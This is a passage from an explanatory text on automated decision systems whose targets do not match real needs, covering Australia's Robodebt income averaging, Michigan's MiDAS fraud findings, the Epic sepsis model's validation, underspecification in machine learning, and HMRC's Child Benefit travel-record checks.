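Acceptable code is correct only if the assumptions hold, and the responses seldom mentioned them. When the prompt simply told the models to train on untreated cases, 2.4% of the older models' acceptable responses and 21% of the newer models' named at least one assumption. An analyst could receive the right code for the hotline data without learning that it is correct only if workers had no unrecorded reasons for their decisions.

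Zhang and Coston tested only for decision dependency. In the healthcare setting, the code they counted as correct still predicted cost, so a hospital that used it would keep underestimating the needs of its Black patients.

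## How can a simple rule produce hundreds of thousands of wrong debts?

A mismatch can cause harm on a national scale even without a model. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on a simple fixed rule that divided a person's pay for the year by the number of fortnights. The government used this rule to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients without a legal basis. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) gives an overview of the commission's findings.

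### A plan to save A$1.7 billion

Australian unemployment and student benefits fall as a person's earnings rise, so recipients have to report what they earn each fortnight. Some report too little, by mistake or on purpose, and receive more than the law allows. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits through its agency Centrelink, had looked for such cases for years by comparing recipients' reports with pay records from the tax office. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Before the department raised a debt, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay information.

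The coalition that won the 2013 election had promised to control the budget, and in January 2015 the new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, spoke of being a "strong welfare cop on the beat". That May, the government announced measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by checking recipients' earnings. The department had found 866,857 possible overpayments in three tax years. At the old pace, staff would have needed 43 years to review them, so the savings depended on removing most staff from the process.

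The department's forecast of A$1.1 billion from these reviews, or about A$1,270 each, was doubtful for other reasons too. As the Royal Commission points out, a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each of those years. Those files had probably yielded most of the money.

### How a discrepancy became a debt

The new process worked as follows:

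1. The tax office told the department how much each employer had paid the recipient in a tax year.
2. Software compared this with the earnings the recipient had declared.
3. If the figures differed, the department wrote to the recipient, asking them to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure.
4. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the pay evenly over the period of employment that the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
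5. Wherever the averaged amount was high enough to reduce the benefit for a fortnight, the software inferred an overpayment. The department could add a 10% penalty and recover the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or through debt collectors.

People now had to show that they didn't owe money, with evidence that could be five years old, whereas previously the department had to establish that they did. The department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months, and some of their employers had since gone out of business. Letters to former recipients often went to old addresses. The department left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to make people respond online.

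Averaging was supposed to be the fallback for people who gave no better information. But only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have predicted that averaging would be the usual method. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. People who replied could also be given a false debt. The first letter asked them to confirm their employer's name and their earnings for the period, and many did so because the annual total was correct, without any warning that the software would then average it.

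The online system also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared earlier, and it could count the same job twice if an employer's name appeared in two forms. Fixing them would have left the averaging in place.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, and then loses their job. For the next 13 fortnights they receive benefit and truthfully report zero earnings. In this invented example, a recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

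- Spreading the pay over the year gives A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight.
- On earnings of A$1,000, the benefit should fall by 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$425.
- The department paid the full benefit, so the software finds A$425 overpaid in each fortnight on benefit.
- Over 13 fortnights the debt comes to 13 × A$425 = A$5,525, or A$6,077.50 with a 10% penalty.

The correct debt is zero. The tax record and the division are accurate, but the person did not earn A$1,000 in any fortnight they claimed for.

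Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had a debt of this kind. Amato worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and claimed a student benefit in the second half, but the department averaged the earnings over the whole year. The software could have assigned the pay to the months of work if employers had given exact dates, but they were only required to give the tax year.

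Averaging is harmless if a person earns the same amount every fortnight and the averaging period matches the time on benefit. It can also be harmless if earnings vary a little. The next table applies the invented income test to pairs of fortnights, for someone on a full benefit of A$500 a fortnight.

| Earnings in the two fortnights | Correct total reduction | Reduction after averaging | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
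| A$500 and A$500 | A$350 | A$350 | None |
| A$400 and A$600 | A$350 | A$350 | None |
| A$0 and A$300 | A$75 | A$0 | A$75 too little |
| A$0 and A$2,000 | A$500 | A$850 | A$350 too much |

In the second row the variation cancels out, because every dollar above A$150 costs the recipient the same 50 cents. In the third, averaging favours the recipient by letting them use the A$150 allowance twice. In the last, the recipient loses the whole A$500, the most they can lose, in the fortnight when they earned money, but averaging moves half of that pay into the other fortnight, when they earned nothing. The second row comes out right only if the software offsets apparent underpayments against apparent overpayments. If it adds up the overpayments alone, it calculates a debt of A$50.

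Whether averaging is valid also depends on the law. A reader commenting on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy noted that another Australian payment, Family Tax Benefit, depends on annual income. For that payment, the tax office's annual figure is the right one to use.

### Why averaging fitted the people it was used on worst

Among honest people, the matching tended to select those whose incomes changed during the year, and averaging works badly for them. Suppose a second person earns A$1,000 every fortnight and is on benefit all year. If they report this truthfully, their reports add up to the tax record and they never receive a letter. If they report only A$500, the records differ by A$13,000, and averaging calculates their debt correctly. The honest person who lost a job halfway through the year owes nothing, but their records differ by A$26,000, twice as much.

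Few benefit recipients with earnings had a steady income. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data on recipients from 2010–11 to 2018–19 for the Royal Commission and summarised the results on Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5% on the main unemployment benefit and 5–10% on parenting payments. More than 80% of those whose income varied had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

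Many people were also on benefit for only part of the year. About 783,000 people were receiving the unemployment benefit at the start of the 2015–16 tax year, and during the year some 500,000 joined and 325,000 left. Parliament had encouraged this pattern by amending social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to persuade recipients to take part-time and casual work, and averaging misrepresented the earnings of the people who did.

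### What officials knew

The Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on a person's actual income each fortnight, so that people would get help when they needed it. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services, the department responsible for this policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that the proposal would need new legislation, and Morrison agreed that the two departments should develop it further.

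By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the departments were preparing the proposal. Withnell told the Commission that he had written the changes that made the proposal look as if it would not involve averaging, and that he had always known it would.

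Some officials identified the mismatch before launch, and others hid it. The table lists later warnings, as the Royal Commission describes them.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reported obviously wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service explained the averaging error in a letter to the minister | Ministers attacked the critics and defended the scheme |
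| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the scheme's legality | Social Services obtained a new internal opinion in favour of averaging and told the Ombudsman, falsely, that the 2014 advice concerned a different process |
| Several occasions | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them | Human Services corrected those cases, did not appeal and went on averaging |
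| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in draft that averaging was not permissible | The departments never had the draft finalised and did not act on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers defending a court case advised that there was no statutory basis for the debt | Human Services set out to recalculate the debt to nil so that the case would end, and sought the Solicitor-General's opinion |

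Human Services obeyed the tribunal's rulings by correcting each debt, but it did not appeal, and so avoided a higher decision on averaging itself. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients couldn't easily cite them. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

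Averaging was not the last resort that officials maintained it was, because the law still let the department require pay details from employers, as its compliance officers had done before. That would have taken staff time, which the savings forecast did not allow for. Officials also maintained that averaging used the best evidence available when someone had not provided any. The department did need a way to act without a reply, since otherwise people could keep overpayments by ignoring its letters, and fewer would answer.

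Morrison has defended the scheme on the ground that averaging was an established practice. In his March 2026 *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026), he welcomed findings that, by his account, showed his evidence on this point had not been untrue. Averaging did predate Robodebt, but according to the Royal Commission, officers had used it in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that it reflected their actual income. Robodebt applied the same calculation automatically, without recipients' agreement.

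In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, settled the dispute by advising that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income throughout the period the employer had declared. This is essentially the condition under which averaging is reliable.

### Refunds and settlements

On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. Soon afterwards it settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration that averaged income could not prove a debt. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose a class action over the money it had collected. The government then promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaged income. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and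 wrote off debts worth A$1.751 billion. Some of these people may have owed something, but the department had no lawful basis for the amounts it demanded.

The Royal Commission estimated that the government spent A$971 million introducing, running and winding back the scheme, for a net loss of A$565 million. Bill Shorten, then the responsible minister, quoted these figures in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. They imply savings of about A$406 million before these costs, compared with the A$1.7 billion the government had expected from the whole package.

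Compensation took much longer than the refunds. The Federal Court approved the first class action settlement in June 2021, which led to payments of about A$112 million in 2022. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence the recipients' lawyers had not seen when they settled, including evidence of what officials had known. Two recipients, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in 2024 to appeal against the settlement, arguing that it was no longer fair. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay more. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral", but the settlement contains no admission of liability.

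The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered to claim, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Under the lawyers' proposal in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), about A$403.6 million would remain for claimants after a fee to the company that funded the case. That would average roughly A$3,200 each if everyone who registered qualified.

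Most people who had paid a debt could choose a fixed sum, between A$750 and A$1,750 according to the notice, or ask for an individual assessment. Under an assessment, a person can receive up to A$50,000 for a physical or psychiatric injury. Assessments also cover relatives of people who died if the debt materially contributed to the death. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028, more than eight years after the averaging stopped.

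### Who answered for it

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported on 11 March 2026. It found that two of them, Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution because key admissions they had made to investigators were not admissible in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

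The anti-corruption body concluded that the other four had not acted corruptly. They included Morrison, whom the Royal Commission had accused of misleading Cabinet, and Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services when the scheme began. Canberra Daily reports that investigators blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to recognise misleading advice. The New Daily (2024) reported that a separate public service inquiry had already found that Campbell committed 12 breaches, including failing to seek legal advice and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny. Bad management on this scale therefore does not necessarily meet the legal definition of corruption.

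The dispute has not quite ended. In July 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reported that a staff member had accused the department's successor of mistreating her for taking part in the Royal Commission.

### Michigan's version

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake before Robodebt began. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to Government Technology, the system decided many fraud cases without staff involvement until August 2015, including some from as far back as 2007.

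Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, and MiDAS spread each quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. Suppose someone earned US$5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job. MiDAS would assign US$400 to each of the nine weeks without work, so a truthful claim for those weeks would look false. MiDAS went further than Robodebt by treating such discrepancies as fraud, although fraud requires an intention to deceive.

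In 2016 the agency reviewed some of the system's fraud findings with the US Department of Labor. Michigan Building Trades (2017) reports that the agency checked 22,427 of the 53,633 cases flagged as fraud and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. A wider review ended in August 2017. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that it covered more than 62,000 people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, and that the agency reversed about 44,000 of the decisions. Refunds came to US$20.8 million.

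The wider review included 22,589 cases that the software started and an investigator then examined. The agency reversed 44% of those, which implies that it reversed about 85% of the fully automated cases.

The State of Michigan explained that, in most of the reversals in its later review, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so these figures do not mean that 93% of the accused owed nothing. In other reversals, the agency found that people had not earned their quarterly wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. In an interim count, the State of Michigan (2017) found no overpayment in 5% of the reversals. The agency was judging its own work, so it may have been slow to concede that a debt did not exist. Even so, spreading income probably explains only part of Michigan's error rate, and the larger mistake was to infer dishonesty from a discrepancy.

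The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give many of the accused proper notice, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Among those who did appeal, judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of cases.

The state agreed to broad reforms in 2017, Bridge Michigan reports. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that people whose property the agency had seized without due process could sue the state for damages. The state settled that autumn for US$20 million, in addition to the earlier refunds.

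### Why two governments made nearly the same mistake

The two governments could have arrived at the same method independently, because both had earnings records that covered longer periods than the claims they were checking. A tax office needs to know what someone earned in a year, and an unemployment insurer can use quarterly wages to decide whether a person has worked enough to qualify. Neither use requires the exact weeks of work. An agency that wants to check a weekly or fortnightly claim against these records can ask employers for more detail, which takes staff, or divide the total evenly across the weeks or fortnights. Division takes very little work and always produces a figure, even for a week or fortnight in which the person earned nothing.

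Both governments also wanted to recover money or limit what they paid out. Michigan had tightened eligibility for benefits two years before introducing MiDAS, and the share of jobless residents who qualified fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. Steve Gray, who later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that the low rate "was baked into the system". Gray had been an advocate for claimants, and the stricter laws would have lowered the rate with any software, so this doesn't show that anyone designed MiDAS to accuse innocent people. A more modest explanation that fits both cases is that a false debt initially counts as a saving, so managers looking for savings have little reason to question it.

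Finally, both agencies reviewed claims that were years old and acted when people did not respond. A letter about an old claim is likely to go to someone who has moved, lost their payslips or doesn't see why it matters. The rule's result then stands unless the person disproves it. The Dutch tax authority was similarly quick to treat parents as fraudsters in the childcare benefits affair, though it did not reach that conclusion by averaging income.

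### A rule that anyone could read

Robodebt's central rule fits in one sentence, although people often blame the harm from automated decisions on models too complicated to inspect. Lawyers at Social Services understood the rule well enough to question its legality before the scheme began. A programmer reading the code would have seen a correct division. To spot the error, the programmer would also have needed to know that the law counts income by the fortnight and that hardly any recipients earn the same amount each fortnight. Terry Dwyer, a former government adviser on taxation, commented on Whiteford's article that he had assumed averaging was a programmer's mistake, because 15 minutes with the legislation would show that it could never be right.

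Only people with access to the rule could read it. Cabinet's version left out averaging, and the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. Publishing the rule in 2015 would probably have exposed the problem sooner. But by January 2017 welfare groups and journalists had worked out what the department was doing and publicly explained why it was wrong, and the averaging continued for almost three more years. The Royal Commission recommended that the rules behind automated decisions be opened to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

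## Why do tests and pilots miss the mismatch?

Australia's Department of Human Services piloted Robodebt in 2015 and went ahead with it anyway. Most organisations try a system before relying on it, either by testing a model on past cases or by running the whole process on a small scale. Both methods catch many faults but tend to miss mismatches, because the people who design the trial usually take the target, the data and the measure of success from the same problem description that the system's designers used.

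### What a test on past cases measures

The standard way to test a predictive model is to set aside a random part of the records, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the outcomes in the held-out part. A model can't pass by memorising its training cases, and if future cases come from the same source, the result is a fair estimate of how often the model will be wrong about them.

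But "wrong" here means different from the recorded outcome. Let f be the model's prediction, Y the recorded outcome and N the outcome the organisation needs to know. The test estimates P(f ≠ Y), while the organisation cares about P(f ≠ N). These can differ by as much as the share of cases in which the record itself gives the wrong answer:

|P(f ≠ N) − P(f ≠ Y)| ≤ P(Y ≠ N)

Suppose a model disagrees with the record in 5% of held-out cases, and the record is wrong in 20%. The model's real error rate is then between 15% and 25%. If developers reduce the disagreement to 1%, the real error rate will still be between 19% and 21%. A larger test set would estimate the 5% or the 1% more precisely, but it would not reveal that the record is wrong in 20% of cases.

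Breaking results down by group doesn't reveal the mismatch if developers compare every group with the same faulty record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the care-management software that predicted cost instead of need. Judged by cost, the software looked about equally reliable for Black and White patients.

The wrong target is usually in place before anyone measures performance. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) examined ten recent papers on tools that support doctors' decisions by analysing the text of health records. From each paper's clinical goal, they worked out what the model should have predicted and who should have supplied the labels, then compared this with the target the developers had used. Where the two differed, the developers had chosen the target to fit the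 available datasets. Some knew that their tool could not serve its main clinical goal and justified carrying on by pointing to other goals. Ten papers from one area of medicine can't show how common this is, but the pattern resembles what happened at CarCorp.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of health-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

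In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation, meaning a test by people other than the developer on patients the developer had not used. It covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552, or 7%, involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would achieve 0.5.)

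According to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American research agency, the model missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Staff therefore had to look at about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Only 7% of all patients with sepsis were missed by clinicians but flagged by the model, and these are the patients an alert could help most.

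In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers attributes the disagreement with Epic to the definition of sepsis, not to a miscalculation by Epic. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning, while the Michigan team used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare. If Epic had tested the tool on another 405,000 encounters using the same billing codes, the results would have been just as reassuring.

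The definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) mention two other likely causes in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The original model used antibiotics as an input, even though doctors who order them often already suspect an infection, and it transferred poorly between hospitals. In external validations, its AUROC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

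In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt model that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one. Wong and colleagues tested the new model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. This time, the independent results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

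Even so, most alerts were false. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the AUROC was highest, about 1.8% of patients in the analysis developed sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of them, the model also flagged about 4% of the other patients. For every 10,000 patients, it flagged 108 correctly and about 390 wrongly. Roughly four in five flagged patients didn't have sepsis, because patients without sepsis far outnumbered those with it. At Michigan the proportion was closer to seven in eight.

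The result also depends on how researchers count alerts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and in the figures above it succeeds if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold. When Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, they found between 21 and 35 alerts for every correct one. A hospital that keeps a watch list might reasonably use the first count, but the second is more relevant to a nurse who has to answer every alert. Suppressing repeat alerts would reduce that second count.

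The definition of sepsis is also unsettled. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new model silently in nine hospitals, so its scores could not influence treatment. They checked the same scores for 198,494 encounters against three definitions in common use. Under the definition Epic had trained the model on, 5,832 patients had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.89. The figures were 2,366 and 0.94 under a definition derived from Medicare's quality rules, and 3,881 and 0.85 under the CDC's.

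Dutta and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors acted. Excluding scores from after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference under Epic's training definition. Excluding scores from after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore came from patients a doctor was already worried about.

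The four-site study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would count as sepsis-free. If the model also missed that patient, the study would have counted the miss as a correct result.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even in the same hospital, two models can behave differently after training on the same data, for the same target, and getting the same test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that predict held-out cases equally well. An arbitrary choice, such as the random numbers used to start training, may affect which of these models the developers get.

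Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D the number of days they remain infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β or D separately. The figures below are invented, and the last row uses the standard formula for the peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD.

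| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate, β | 0.40 a day | 0.25 a day |
| Infectious period, D | 5 days | 20 days |
| Early growth, β − 1/D | 0.20 a day | 0.20 a day |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 15% | 48% |

Both forecasts fit the early cases equally well, and a test on held-out days from the same weeks could not separate them. A health ministry that used forecast A to plan hospital beds could have less than a third of the beds it needed. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D where the computer's search began. A different kind of evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious, would help.

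The same thing happens with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants occur together in clusters, and the models differed only in which variant they used to represent each cluster. They were about equally accurate for British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied much more for people from other backgrounds. A model's accuracy for the first group was only weakly related to its accuracy for the second (a rank correlation of 0.135). The team found similar problems in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

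Underspecification is a different problem from a wrong target, and it arose in the epidemic simulation even though the target was right and the equations were exactly right. As a remedy, D'Amour and colleagues suggest stress tests, which check for a particular behaviour that the application requires. Developers can compare accuracy between groups, try data from a different instrument, or change one irrelevant detail of a case and see whether the prediction changes. The paper's results suggest that meeting such requirements need not reduce ordinary accuracy, because a suitable model may already be among the equally accurate ones.

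However, a stress test only checks requirements that someone has thought of. Developers can test for differences between hospitals' scanners if they know about them, but someone who believes that spending measures illness has no reason to test cases where spending doesn't reflect how ill a patient is.

### Accurate predictions that don't help

A hospital could have the right target and a dependable model and still save no lives, because staff also have to act on the score, and their action has to work for the patients they choose. The four-site sepsis study did not measure whether patients were more likely to survive, and Wong and colleagues call for research on this. Liu and colleagues argue that organisations should judge a predictive system by its effect on people, as they would any other change of policy.

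The people at highest risk are not always the ones who would benefit most from help. Suppose a college can tutor 100 students. In group A, 80 of every 100 students would drop out without tutoring and 76 with it. In group B, 40 would drop out without tutoring and 20 with it. If the college used a perfectly accurate risk model to choose whom to tutor, it would choose students from group A and prevent 4 dropouts, when tutoring group B would have prevented 20. In the notation of the hotline example, the model ranks students by E[Y(0) | X], their risk without help, but the number of dropouts prevented depends on E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], how much help reduces that risk.

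The college might still prefer to help the students who are struggling most, and Liu and colleagues accept that this can be a good reason to select students by risk. They want organisations to make that choice openly, after finding out what they would give up. Finding that out requires data on outcomes with and without help, which a held-out test doesn't provide. The table lists several ways to get this data.

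| Design | What the organisation compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised access | Cases in which staff see the score and cases in which they don't | Costly, and staff may pay more attention to the score during a trial |
| Cut-off comparison (regression discontinuity) | People just above the threshold for action and people just below it | Applies only to people near the threshold |
| Tie-breaking | People at the threshold who get a limited place by lot and those who don't | Applies only where there are too few places |
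| Before and after | Outcomes before and after the system arrives | Other changes may have happened at the same time |
| Reanalysis of past cases | Actual outcomes and an estimate of what a new rule would have achieved | Depends on assumptions such as ignorability and overlap |

Randomising whether decision-makers see a score can show whether it changes their decisions, which accuracy figures don't measure. In Dane County, Wisconsin, software calculated a risk score for every defendant awaiting trial, and for 30 months from 2017 judges saw the score only in randomly selected cases. Liu and colleagues report that seeing it made little difference overall to judges' decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. No test of the software could have predicted this, because the scores were equally accurate whether or not a judge saw them.

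Other trials have had better results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. By contrast, an early-warning system for school dropouts in Wisconsin seems to have had little or no effect, although that evidence is observational.

Before-and-after studies are easier to run and can reveal unintended effects. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges became more lenient overall, but among defendants with low or moderate scores, White defendants benefited considerably more than Black defendants.

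Even a good trial may not predict results at full scale. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health service that did well in a pilot but proved ineffective in a larger trial. The non-profit that ran it had limited staff, so every patient who joined slowed the help others received. The British tax authority, HMRC, also ran short of suitable staff when it expanded its checks on Child Benefit.

### What the Child Benefit pilot found

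The law that let HMRC use the Home Office's travel records required HMRC to begin with a pilot. HMRC randomly sampled 200,000 Child Benefit claimants, and the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. After initial checks, HMRC opened 3,656 enquiries between March and December 2024, stopped those families' payments, and found 61% of them ineligible. Its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error in about 50% of cases.

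The 61% was a good measurement. With a random sample of that size, chance alone would move it by less than two percentage points either way. The table compares the pilot with the first rollout, using National Audit Office figures. Its percentages include the matches that the payroll check removed, so the pilot's rate appears as 54%.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
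| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%), before any contact | 5,327 (22%), after payments had stopped |
| Found eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Even excluding the 5,327 families whom the payroll check cleared, HMRC found only 49% of families ineligible, compared with 61% on the same basis in the pilot. The National Audit Office agrees with HMRC that accepting confirmation by telephone probably lowered the standard of proof.

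If the rate does depend on how much proof HMRC demands, the pilot's 61% partly measured how many families could provide that proof, not just how many had emigrated. Families who didn't reply lost their benefit, and presumably counted as ineligible. People who have left the country are less likely to answer a letter, so a missing reply is some evidence of emigration, but the Robodebt letters show how weak such evidence can be. The auditors did not look at individual claims, so there is no independent figure for how many of these families were living in Britain.

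### How HMRC changed what it had tested

In April 2025 HMRC presented the pilot's results to a board that oversees such data sharing across government, co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. At a workshop in May, analysts and operational and policy staff decided to move the payroll check to the end of the process and to send a longer form to people who had travelled to most other European countries. In June HMRC asked the board to approve wider use, and the board recommended it. HMRC received final approval in July without having mentioned either change.

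HMRC had not broken the rules, which required it to report changes to the method during the pilot but not afterwards. It regarded the payroll check as an internal matter. The board's job was to consider whether the data sharing was lawful, necessary and proportionate, not to supervise what HMRC did with the results, but the board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes. Inside HMRC, no single senior official was responsible for the exercise, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the changes. The workshop staff said they had felt empowered to decide. Anyone who might have objected could point to the pilot's success, although it had tested a different process.

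HMRC overlooked the third change, the extension of the matching period from 12 months to five years, because the share of claimants whom the Home Office matched stayed about the same. That share can stay the same even when different kinds of people are matched. If 2% of claimants match in both years, the first 2% might be people who left recently, while the second includes people who came home years ago. HMRC would have had to look at the dates of the trips to see the difference.

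The longer period made it more likely that HMRC would question a parent about an absence that had ended before the child was born. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes two mothers who had not travelled. Sharna Vincent had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 but fell seriously ill. Two years later, HMRC wrote that it had information she had left the country. She had worked for the same company for 30 years, so the payroll check would very likely have cleared her. Jess Paine never checked in for a flight to Mexico in March 2024. A 12-month search would probably have missed both bookings.

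The payroll check would not have helped Paine, who is self-employed and so not in the payroll system. HMRC knew about this gap during the pilot, and also knew that the travel records were incomplete. Britain does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and the data on people arriving were not on the systems that the Home Office uses for sharing. The matching relied on airline records alone, so anyone who flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear never to have returned.

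The gap at the Irish land border would have been hard to spot in the pilot's overall results. About 800 of the claimants in the first rollout, or 3.4%, lived in Northern Ireland. If the share was similar in the pilot, only about 120 of its 3,656 enquiries concerned families there. Even if HMRC had been wrong about all of those families, the overall success rate would have fallen by at most about three percentage points. To find the problem in the pilot, HMRC would have needed to count the Northern Ireland results separately.

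### Two months of warnings

The rollout started slowly enough that it could have served as a second trial. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then expanded quickly from the middle of September. But families had a month to reply, and HMRC was counting compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented. It had no direct measure of how families were faring, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise.

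Telephone calls revealed the mismatch. In the week beginning 15 September, HMRC handled calls equal to 4% of its open enquiries, and two weeks later the figure was 13%. HMRC had expected more calls as the exercise grew, and realised only in mid-October that it had to act. In the two weeks from 13 October, it opened 9,839 enquiries, more than in any other fortnight.

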